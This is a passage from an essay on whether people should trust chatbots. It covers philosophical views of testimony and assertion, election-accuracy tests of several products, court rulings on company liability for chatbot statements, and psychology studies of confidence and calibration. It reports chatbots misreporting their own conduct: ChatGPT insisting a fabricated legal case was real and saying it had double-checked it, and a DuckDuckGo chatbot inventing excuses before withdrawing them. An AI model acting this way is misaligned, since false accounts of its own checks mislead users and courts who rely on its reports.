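*Authority* means accepting a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be such a source, because it has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to what they talk about. He compares it to a program that has learned chess from transcripts, commentary and gossip. That program might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or offer an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

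This shows that a chatbot is not an authority in the way a scholar is, but passengers sensibly rely on a railway timetable, which has no concern for truth either. Magnus also said that genuine citation requires looking things up in a database, which many chatbots have since started doing. The authority then belongs to the cited page, which the reader can open. How much this helps depends on the pages. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

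*Style* means trusting someone because they write like an expert. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between being able to talk like a specialist and being able to do the specialist's work. In people the two abilities tend to go together, but a language model can have the first without the second. Access to search doesn't fix this, since a chatbot can still summarise a source badly in excellent prose.

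Magnus gives an example from his own field of judging a claim by its *content*, meaning whether it is plausible in itself. He asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers. One reply traced the name to William James, Karl Popper and C.I. Lewis. A reader can reject this without knowing any philosophy, because the name itself contains Rudner and Douglas. Implausible content is therefore a good reason to disbelieve a chatbot, but according to Magnus, plausible content is a poor reason to believe one, because a chatbot gives no warning when it is guessing. His claim about warnings is too strong as a general rule, since some chatbots do hedge.

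Testing a source on what one already knows also fails in this example. Magnus calls this method calibration, but *spot-checking* is a clearer name because it doesn't involve matching confidence to accuracy. When he asked about the thesis directly, ChatGPT replied that it had no information. When he instead began by asking about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, the answer could be pretty good. He then asked how the thesis was connected to it and got several paragraphs, often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have found the answer on that topic sound and trusted the one about the thesis.

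Magnus says it would be a coincidence if a human source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. With a chatbot, the overlap may be systematic, because readers and language models both tend to do best on widely documented subjects. The questions a reader can check therefore tend to be the easy ones. Search should help, because a chatbot that finds one of the few papers on the thesis no longer has to make up the missing information. Magnus's example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023 and is weak evidence about products that can look up the papers.

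*Sampling* means believing only what several sources agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that anyone who also consults traditional sources might as well skip the chatbot. He is right that agreement proves little, because chatbots can share a mistake. But disagreement is a useful warning, as when ChatGPT's answer about the thesis changed with the preceding conversation. A chatbot can also help by finding a source for the user to read, since checking a document is often quicker than finding it. Magnus doubts that many people will read the source, and expects them to stop at the chatbot as they now stop at the first website.

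Magnus concludes that nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. This is close to reductionism, and the most obvious reason would be a track record. But he also doubts that a chatbot can have a meaningful track record, because results vary with the product, the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the product.

### How specific a track record has to be

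A test before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows that testers can measure reliability on a narrow subject, and how much the result depends on the product. McQue (2026) reported it for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

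The average hides differences between chatbots that matter to voters. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7% errors. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

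McQue also reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface instead of the public website. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the website. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, even if it does not explain the errors. The same model can have different instructions and search tools in different products, so a score from one interface may not hold for another.

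Products also change while people are testing them. In about early February 2026, during the study for the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links. The change varied by topic and seemed more pronounced for elections. An error rate measured the previous autumn would have described a service that some voters no longer received.

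Testers also count different things. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The first figure is well over twice the 13.9% for voting logistics, but the testers used different products and questions, and a long answer about a political controversy has more room for error than a polling date. The difference therefore doesn't show that chatbots improved between May and October.

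So Magnus is right that no single number describes a chatbot's reliability, but a narrower number can still be useful. A voter who knew the October results would have had good reason to check Claude's answer about a deadline, whatever its tone. But outside testers cover few subjects, and users can't easily fill the gap themselves. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 13.9% of the time and a user checks ten unrelated answers. The chance that all ten are right is $0.861^{10}$, or about 22%, so a perfect score over ten checks is weak evidence that the chatbot's error rate is below 13.9%. Even twenty checks would turn up no errors about 5% of the time. Most people check far less systematically, and if a chatbot talks them out of a justified doubt, they will remember that answer as one it got right.

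## The view that no one stands behind a machine's words

Someone who relies on a speaker's track record treats the speaker's words as evidence, much as a falling barometer is evidence of rain. Some philosophers object that this leaves out what happens when one person tells another something. Richard Moran's "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) is the best-known statement of their position, the *assurance view*. On this view, a woman who tells her neighbour that the shop is shut both reveals what she thinks and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, and her taking responsibility gives him a reason to believe it.

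Moran borrows a contrast from Paul Grice. A photograph of two lovers is evidence of the affair even if someone finds it lying in the street. A drawing of the same scene is evidence only if someone uses it to assert that the scene happened, and then its value as evidence depends on that person's word.

On this view, asking a person "are you sure?" makes sense because someone who says yes has more to lose by being wrong. The reply telling the lawyer Steven Schwartz that Varghese was a real case was worded like a guarantee, but nobody had given one.

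Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper seems to learn as much from a remark as the person it was meant for, although nobody has assured the eavesdropper of anything. So assurance may not be necessary for knowledge. It is also not enough, because a speaker can take full responsibility for a claim she is badly placed to judge, and this second point matters more for chatbots.

### The testimony gap

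Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that testimony requires someone who is responsible for it. They start from the claim, accepted by most writers on the ethics of AI, that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They explain this by arguing that only a being that could feel remorse or suffer punishment can be responsible, and that people recognise remorse by faces, voices and bodies, so nobody knows what remorse would be in something like a filing cabinet. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but any other reason for denying that machines can be responsible would support their argument equally well.

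The next premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action in which the speaker undertakes to defend the claim with reasons and to accept what follows from it. Anyone who says that an object is pure copper must also accept that it conducts electricity. The commitment extends to behaviour, so a two-year-old who says that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a toy and leave does not really mean it.

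If speakers must answer for their assertions, and machines can't answer for anything, then machines can't make assertions. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it.

That phrase seems too strong, as one of Sparrow and Flenady's own examples suggests. They compare AI outputs to the squawks of Brandom's imagined parrot, which reliably says "That is red!" at red things. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as one could from a photocell, though the parrot has made no judgement. Sparrow and Flenady say that a person may watch a machine, find that its outputs track something and form beliefs accordingly, but that the person is responsible for those beliefs. If so, the outputs were already evidence for that person before anyone vouched for them to others.

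They think people overlook the gap because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it. Whoever vouches for the machine need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone with a reputation for sound judgement has found it reliable over time. In practice this is close to asking for a track record, but it also requires that someone has examined the record and will answer for it.

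A lawyer's signature on a court filing meets that demand, at least formally. Peter LoDuca's signature on the Avianca filing gave the judge someone to penalise, but it did not make the filing more reliable, because he had not read the cases. Sparrow and Flenady recognise that someone who vouches for a machine's output but can only say "the machine said so" has offered an excuse, not a justification, and that it may be unjust to blame people for outputs they could not check. They expect society to hide this problem without ever solving it.

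Some of their supporting points depend on what machines can currently do. For example, they say ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and developers could connect a language model to one. Their main point would still stand, because nobody could hold the car itself to account for running the light.

### A source that could easily be wrong

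Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, reaches a similarly strict conclusion with a different argument. He distinguishes trust in people from trust in objects. A friend who lets us down betrays our trust, whereas a car that won't start only disappoints us. To deserve the trust we place in people, an informant must at least believe what they say. Pritchard uses Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils learn the right things, but would probably feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe them. He argues that generative AI does not understand its own output and so can't believe it, which makes it more like an object such as a thermometer than a person who lies.

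That leaves the kind of trust a skydiver has in a parachute. Pritchard thinks such trust is appropriate only if the result is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every jump. Nobody should trust this parachute, even though it is statistically reliable.

The parachute example is less decisive than it looks, because failing once in a hundred jumps is also terrible by ordinary statistical standards. Pritchard's lottery case separates safety from probability more clearly. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but they don't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know. Pritchard asks readers to imagine an acquaintance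 who tears up their ticket because of the odds alone. Most people would be appalled and say the acquaintance didn't know it was a losing ticket.

Pritchard holds that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false, and that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. It usually gives accurate answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it also produces false ones easily and in surprising ways. His examples include invented sources and image descriptions that go badly wrong after pixel changes that people cannot see. He concludes that someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot made it does not know that the claim is true, even when it is. Someone who also checks the claim may well know it.

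He also relies on the claim that a chatbot usually retracts a false answer as soon as the user flags it. He takes this as a sign of indifference to truth, since a deceiver would have defended the answer. ChatGPT did defend its false answer about Varghese, so chatbots don't always retract, and only experiments can show how often they do. The safety argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a source that defends its errors can be just as unsafe as one that drops them.

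### What a falling error rate would change

The lottery case suggests that Pritchard's argument still applies however far a model's error rate falls, because no error rate is low enough by itself to give knowledge. Suppose a ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, and a newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. Someone who concludes from the odds that the ticket lost is a hundred times less likely to be wrong than someone who reads the result in the newspaper, but on Pritchard's view only the newspaper's reader has knowledge.

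How the errors arise matters more. Suppose two chatbots are each wrong 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of error each time someone asks it any question. Over a hundred attempts at the same question, it has a 63% chance of giving at least one false answer, and any true answer it gives could easily have been false. The second always gets the same 1% of questions wrong and the rest right. Most of its answers are stable, but a user who can't tell which questions it gets wrong could still easily have asked one of them. Real chatbots probably combine both patterns. ChatGPT's answers about Varghese changed from one attempt to the next, so they were fragile in Pritchard's sense.

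A lower error rate therefore answers the argument only if something now guards against the remaining errors. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute for this reason. A chatbot could have a similar safeguard, such as a program that looks up every court case the chatbot cites in a database and blocks the answer if a case isn't there. An invented case could then not easily reach the user, although a misleading summary of a real one still could. Pritchard accepts that developers may solve the problem and limits his conclusion to current generative AI.

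However, safety seems less important for deciding what to do than Pritchard suggests. Suppose one parachute nearly fails on every jump but actually fails once in a million, while a sturdier one fails once in a thousand because somebody packs it wrongly. A skydiver should choose the flimsy one. Likewise, a patient without access to a doctor might sensibly rely on a very accurate chatbot while admitting that this falls short of knowledge. Pritchard's argument is a good reason to check answers when possible, but a weak reason to prefer a safer source that is less accurate.

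### The charge of bullshit

Pritchard adds that AI's untrustworthiness explains why people often compare it to bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the charge in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and perhaps hard, depending on whether it makes sense to attribute intentions to it. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both true and false answers.

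That last point is right, but if the soft sense also covers a railway timetable, it doesn't help us decide whether to rely on a source.

Critics can also argue that models have some connection to truth. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) quote this view in *Chatbot apologies* but doubt it. The finding that larger models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions gives Williams and Bayne's view some support, because a system that didn't register the difference between true and false at all could not be well calibrated.

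Magnus and colleagues extend the charge to apologies. In one of their examples, from November 2024, a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot, which was running a model called Llama, for links to its sources. The chatbot replied that it could not give any. When the user asked why, it cited copyright and the risk of seeming to endorse a source. The user objected that this made no sense. The chatbot then said that its training data contained no web addresses, withdrew the claims about copyright and apologised. A person who invented two excuses and then withdrew them would be expected to explain why, and an apology would normally commit them to doing better. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't make such a commitment.

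They do allow that a more capable system's apologies could carry information, if it apologized more profusely for worse mistakes and not at all when it had made none. An "I'm certain" that appears mostly with correct answers also carries information, even from a machine that takes no responsibility.

### Assertion, half-assertion and make-believe

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a machine can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it talks to can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs that function, but the model still fails the second requirement. Sanctions matter because assertion is a social practice with rules, and people need some way to enforce them.

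This view is more precise than the charge of bullshit because it allows that training can change what a model's output is for. Developers do retrain a model when raters mark down its answers, which looks a little like a sanction. But a user who receives a false answer can't impose that sanction and can at most stop using the product.

Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, *proto-assertion*, based on how children learn to assert. A small child's statements have some features of assertion before they have all of them, and the same may be true of a chatbot's. On this account, Brandom's two-year-old partly asserts that the house is on fire. The comparison is attractive because it avoids an all-or-nothing choice, but it doesn't help listeners decide how much to believe, and parents still check whether the house is on fire.

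Another reply accepts that chatbots assert nothing but denies that this matters much. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that their outputs are literally meaningless, because no one intends anything by them, but meaningful within a game of make-believe in which the user treats the text as the words of a fictional character. Users need not be deluded to do this, and they can learn about the real world this way. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot.

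Mallory's best example is the pocket calculator. It has no intentions and makes no promises, yet people learn the answers to sums from it because its outputs are reliably correct. Sparrow and Flenady would presumably say that the manufacturer has vouched for it. Perhaps it has, but a shopkeeper who found an unbranded calculator and tested it thoroughly could surely learn sums from it too. Mallory leaves open how far people should rely on any particular chatbot in the same way, since that depends on how it works and what data it uses.

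The make-believe account helps to explain what goes wrong when a chatbot defends an error by saying it has double-checked that a legal case exists. In the make-believe, the character has done the check. A user who concludes that the case really exists may be right or wrong about the law. But if the chatbot had no means of checking, a user who also believes that the check really happened has mistaken part of the character's story for an event.

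### Making the company answer

If a chatbot can't stand behind its words, perhaps the company that runs it can. Butlin and Viebahn say people can use AI systems to make *proxy assertions*, in which the machine supplies the words and a person makes the claim. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that this solves the problem, because a statement or promise creates commitments between a speaker and a particular listener. He thinks the responsibility would most naturally fall on the chatbot itself. We would then have to either deny that chatbots speak or widen the concept of responsibility to include them.

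In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger whose grandmother had died that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The decision does not bind other courts.

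The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, took the same view on 12 May 2026. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors are two television doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. When asked for their exact title, it gave "specialists in aesthetic medicine", and in reply to a third question it gave "specialists in aesthetic treatments". They held no specialist qualification, and the last two titles don't exist. All three replies ended by offering an appointment.

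Aesthetify argued that the system generated its answers autonomously from probabilities, so they were not the company's own conduct. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to talk to customers. The company evidently controlled it, since after the complaint it quickly added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist. The judges also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes. They left open whether a company is responsible for false replies that a user provokes with leading questions, a question that would matter in a case like Schwartz's.

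The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German decisions may be signs that companies will in effect be strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

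Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), went further on 28 May, because its case involved a search engine summarising other people's pages. A search for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced a Google AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results. The overview began with "yes" and linked two publishing companies to dubious practices. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

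Google argued that users could see the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Being able to check a claim does not free the person who makes it from liability, and this overview gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link anyway. They also saw a gap much like Sparrow and Flenady's, because the linked websites had never made the accusation, and if Google were not liable for it, the publishers might have no one to sue.

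The ruling is a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

American law is less settled. DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026, but notes that a 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still dispute causation and whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Bhardwaj, in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, urges American courts to follow the Munich decision. He argues that the federal law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts was never meant to cover text that a company's own product generates.

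This kind of liability is not quite assurance in Moran's sense, because his speaker takes on responsibility freely, whereas Air Canada, Aesthetify and Google all went to court to deny it. And only the Canadian passenger received money for believing a chatbot; the German cases protected consumers in general and two defamed businesses. Liability can still give companies a reason to prevent errors, and a user may count that as some evidence of reliability.

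The strength of that evidence depends on whether the company could have known the answer. A clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, and the Munich court thought Google could at least compare an overview with its source pages. When a general-purpose chatbot answers a legal question from training alone, the company has no source pages to compare the answer with, and a filter on one word won't help. The company can compensate people afterwards, but unless it adds a way to check the answers, it is vouching for claims it can verify no better than the user can.

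## How people judge speakers by their confidence

A listener who doesn't know a speaker's record, and has nobody to vouch for it, can still judge by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people do this, which they have studied mostly with fictional financial advisers and courtroom witnesses. According to the *confidence heuristic*, people assume a more confident speaker knows more. According to the *calibration hypothesis*, people trust speakers whose confidence matches their accuracy, so a speaker who is sure and wrong loses more trust than one who is unsure and wrong. Both accounts predict that people will believe a confident stranger, but they differ on what happens once people learn the stranger's record.

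### Financial advisers and mock witnesses

The best-known evidence for the heuristic comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). College students compared two fictional advisers who estimated the chances that each of 24 stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other agreed with the first on the direction of every stock but gave probabilities 15 points more extreme, such as 80% instead of 65%, so both picked the right direction equally often. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University (2001), Stone's employer. They tended to think this adviser knew more, and in the last of three experiments the extra confidence also affected how many correct predictions they thought the adviser had made.

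There is a less damning explanation for the students' choice. Suppose a stock really has a 65% chance of rising. When it rises, the adviser who said 80% was closer to the outcome than the one who said 65%, so someone who awards a point for each stock will give the overconfident adviser about two points in three. A better score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0, because it penalises large misses more heavily. A lower average is better:

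$$\text{65\% forecast: } 0.65 \times 0.35^2 + 0.35 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{80\% forecast: } 0.65 \times 0.20^2 + 0.35 \times 0.80^2 = 0.25$$

The moderate adviser is slightly better, but a student who only counted wins would have preferred the other, even without treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

The calibration hypothesis comes from studies of mock witnesses. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave 48 students one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either certain or uncertain, and in half the versions made an error, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. Jarrett (2007),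 in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, adds that a prosecution witness who was wrong but had admitted doubt was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who had made no error.

In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unconfident one. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses were wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible. The errors were not about the accident, so people were using them to judge how reliable each witness was.

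Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) concluded that people assume a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy until they have evidence about that particular speaker. This resembles the default trust that non-reductionists defend, but when two speakers disagree, people trust the more confident one.

### Guessing weights from photographs

The adviser and witness studies differed in too many ways to show why their results conflicted. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tried to find out by varying confidence and accuracy separately. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten people from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, participants divided their confidence among ten-pound weight ranges, read an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100.

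Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each photograph. For the last five, every adviser gave the right weight band without stating a confidence level, and participants got no feedback. This tested whether the earlier impressions lasted.

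The researchers measured *credibility* by averaging six ratings, such as agreement with "I trusted my advisor". They measured *persuasiveness* by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means the participant adopted it completely. The table gives the average credibility ratings, along with those from a group in a later experiment who also received free feedback.

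| Adviser | Credibility, first experiment | Credibility, later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right and 95% sure | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and 30% sure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and 30% sure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and 95% sure | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first experiment, being wrong lowered the confident adviser's credibility by 1.77 points and the unsure adviser's by 0.83. This supports the calibration hypothesis, but accuracy affected credibility much more than calibration did. The paper does not give standardised effect sizes, but its test statistics imply that, leaving aside variation due to the other factors, accuracy accounts for about 44% of the variation in credibility and the extra penalty for confident errors accounts for about 9%.

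People criticised the confidently wrong adviser most, but there was no clear sign that they followed that adviser less than the hesitant one who was equally wrong. They moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% of the way towards inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference. The surprisingly high 54% may be partly due to the instructions, which said that the advisers had seen full-body pictures.

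For the later experiment, the researchers recruited 377 people and varied the feedback. One group learned after each of five photographs how accurate the adviser had been, another never did, and a third could buy the information. It cost one lottery ticket per photograph, when the most anyone could earn from a photograph was two. Confidence now affected persuasiveness:

| Feedback about the adviser | Persuasiveness, 95% sure | Persuasiveness, 30% sure |
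|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference with free feedback could be due to chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. People varied a great deal in how they used advice, so confidence accounts for only about 7% of the variation without feedback and about 5% when feedback was for sale. Without feedback, wrong advice moved people as far as right advice.

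People rated a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54 when they had no feedback and 4.41 when they could see that the adviser was right. Yet they moved about as far towards the advice in both cases (0.89 and 0.84). Asking people how much they trust a source may therefore understate its influence on them.

One step of the argument against defended errors is that people check confident answers less, and the group that could buy feedback provides evidence for it. Out of five opportunities, participants with an unsure adviser bought feedback 1.58 times on average, while those with a confident adviser bought it 0.63 times. With the unsure adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% with the confident one. Confidence accounted for about 9% of the variation in purchases, and whether the adviser was right made no difference.

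The confident adviser was about twice as persuasive as the unsure one among people who never bought feedback (0.83 against 0.42), but the two were equally persuasive among people who did. Buying feedback may not be what protected the buyers, since people who chose to buy it may have been warier from the start. Even so, confidence helped a wrong adviser by making the advice more persuasive and by discouraging people from checking it.

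These results partly reconcile the two accounts. People penalise misplaced confidence when they can easily see it, and otherwise tend to follow the confident speaker. Price and Stone's students saw how the stocks performed, but Sah and colleagues note that the students made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. The gap between their advisers was also only 15 points, compared with 65 in the weight experiments. An adviser who says 80% when 65% would be right will expect about 19 successes in 24 forecasts but have about 16, a difference that luck can easily hide. Mild overconfidence may therefore do little harm to a speaker's reputation.

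### When following the confident speaker makes sense

Sah and colleagues assigned confidence independently of accuracy, so it was useless as evidence. In ordinary life, confidence and accuracy often go together. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, gave people different amounts of information and let their confidence follow from it. In the first of three experiments, 28 pairs of students looked at nine photographs of faces. Each student also had a police-style composite picture of a suspect, which the other could not see. On the key trials, one student's composite closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's did not strongly resemble any. The students talked for up to two minutes and then each chose a face separately. They earned 40p each if both chose the right face, 20p each if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

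The pair settled on the better-informed student's choice in 61% of trials and on the other's in 32%. People who had only the poor composite chose the right face 7% of the time when alone, in a pilot study, and 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. People with the good composite did slightly worse after a discussion, choosing correctly 66% of the time compared with 73% alone. Overall, deferring to the surer partner was a good policy.

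The effect was larger when the pairs had less to discuss. In another experiment, they judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and the better-informed partner prevailed in 86% of trials, against 8% for the other. A third experiment gave almost the same result whether the partners talked face to face or by instant message, so people could evidently convey confidence without tone of voice or facial expression. One cue was who proposed an answer first. Always backing that person would have meant backing the better-informed partner 73% of the time.

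In 1995, the economists Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that the heuristic of following the more confident person leads to good joint decisions when the two people have the same interests and express confidence in proportion to what they know. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years. The dealer may know more about the car than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confidence, because the dealer wants a sale.

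But shared interests are not always enough. In the third experiment, dominant people and those less open to new experience were more persuasive when their evidence was weak. Answering first also correlated with persuasiveness about equally whether the evidence was weak (0.43) or strong (0.40). Because the researchers varied people's evidence rather than their confidence, some of the persuasion in the face task may have come from what people said about features such as ears and hairstyles.

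People can also become more confident without knowing more, even when nobody lies. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe what could happen before people understood the dangers of eyewitness misidentification. A witness would hesitantly pick a suspect out of a lineup, and an officer would say the choice was clearly right. The reassurance added nothing to what the witness had seen, but it raised the witness's confidence. By the trial the witness was honestly certain, and the jury might convict because of that certainty.

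### Which expressions of doubt people dislike

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, found that how people judge advisers who admit doubt depends on how the advisers express it. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". They did not object to advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When people had to choose between advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. As an exception, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions that people disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably".

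People can like an adviser without following the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants to test whether adding a range to a forecast affects how often people follow it. For example, some people read a forecast that two American football teams would score 45 points in total, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Across the ten studies about sport, adding the range made people about three percentage points more likely to use the forecast instead of their own, and the increase was statistically significant in five of them. The adviser was a statistical model in all but two of the 12 studies, so there is less evidence about human advisers. That evidence suggests that giving a sensible range doesn't reduce their influence, but it offers little support for using one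 to increase it.

Most of these studies asked for forecasts, such as the score of next Sunday's game, which nobody can know for certain. Giving a range conveys how unpredictable the game is, whereas "I'm not sure" describes only the speaker's own doubt. When a question has a known answer, such as whether a court case exists, doubt suggests that the speaker doesn't know it. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) cites an earlier finding by Kominsky and colleagues that fits this explanation. People were more likely to believe a confident speaker when the information was knowable, and a cautious one when it was not.

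Listeners also differ in how they interpret confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose intuitive answers are usually wrong. People with low scores took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence. That tendency disappeared when the situation seemed highly certain, so being reflective may give little protection against a confident wrong answer to a factual question.

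Enjoying thought is also different from reflecting in this sense. Price and Stone's last experiment suggested that people who like thinking hard preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than others did.

Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even when their average confidence was lower. This is sensible, because confidence that never varies doesn't help listeners tell which forecasts to trust more. The finding suggests that a speaker can admit doubt about some answers and still seem knowledgeable.

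### When a mistake has a good excuse

A confident speaker can be wrong through carelessness or bad luck. Pozzi and Mazzarella tested whether listeners care about the difference, using two online experiments with 108 and 109 native English speakers. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars. One was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but unsure about the passenger.

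Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose whose statement to believe. They did this three times: after reading the statements, after learning whether the witnesses had identified the right man, and after learning how good the evidence for the identification had been. In one experiment both witnesses were wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the other both were right, but security footage showed that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

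| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness | Share believing the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong man, good evidence* | | | |
| Statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The man had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| *Right man, poor evidence* | | | |
| Statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
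| Neither could see his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

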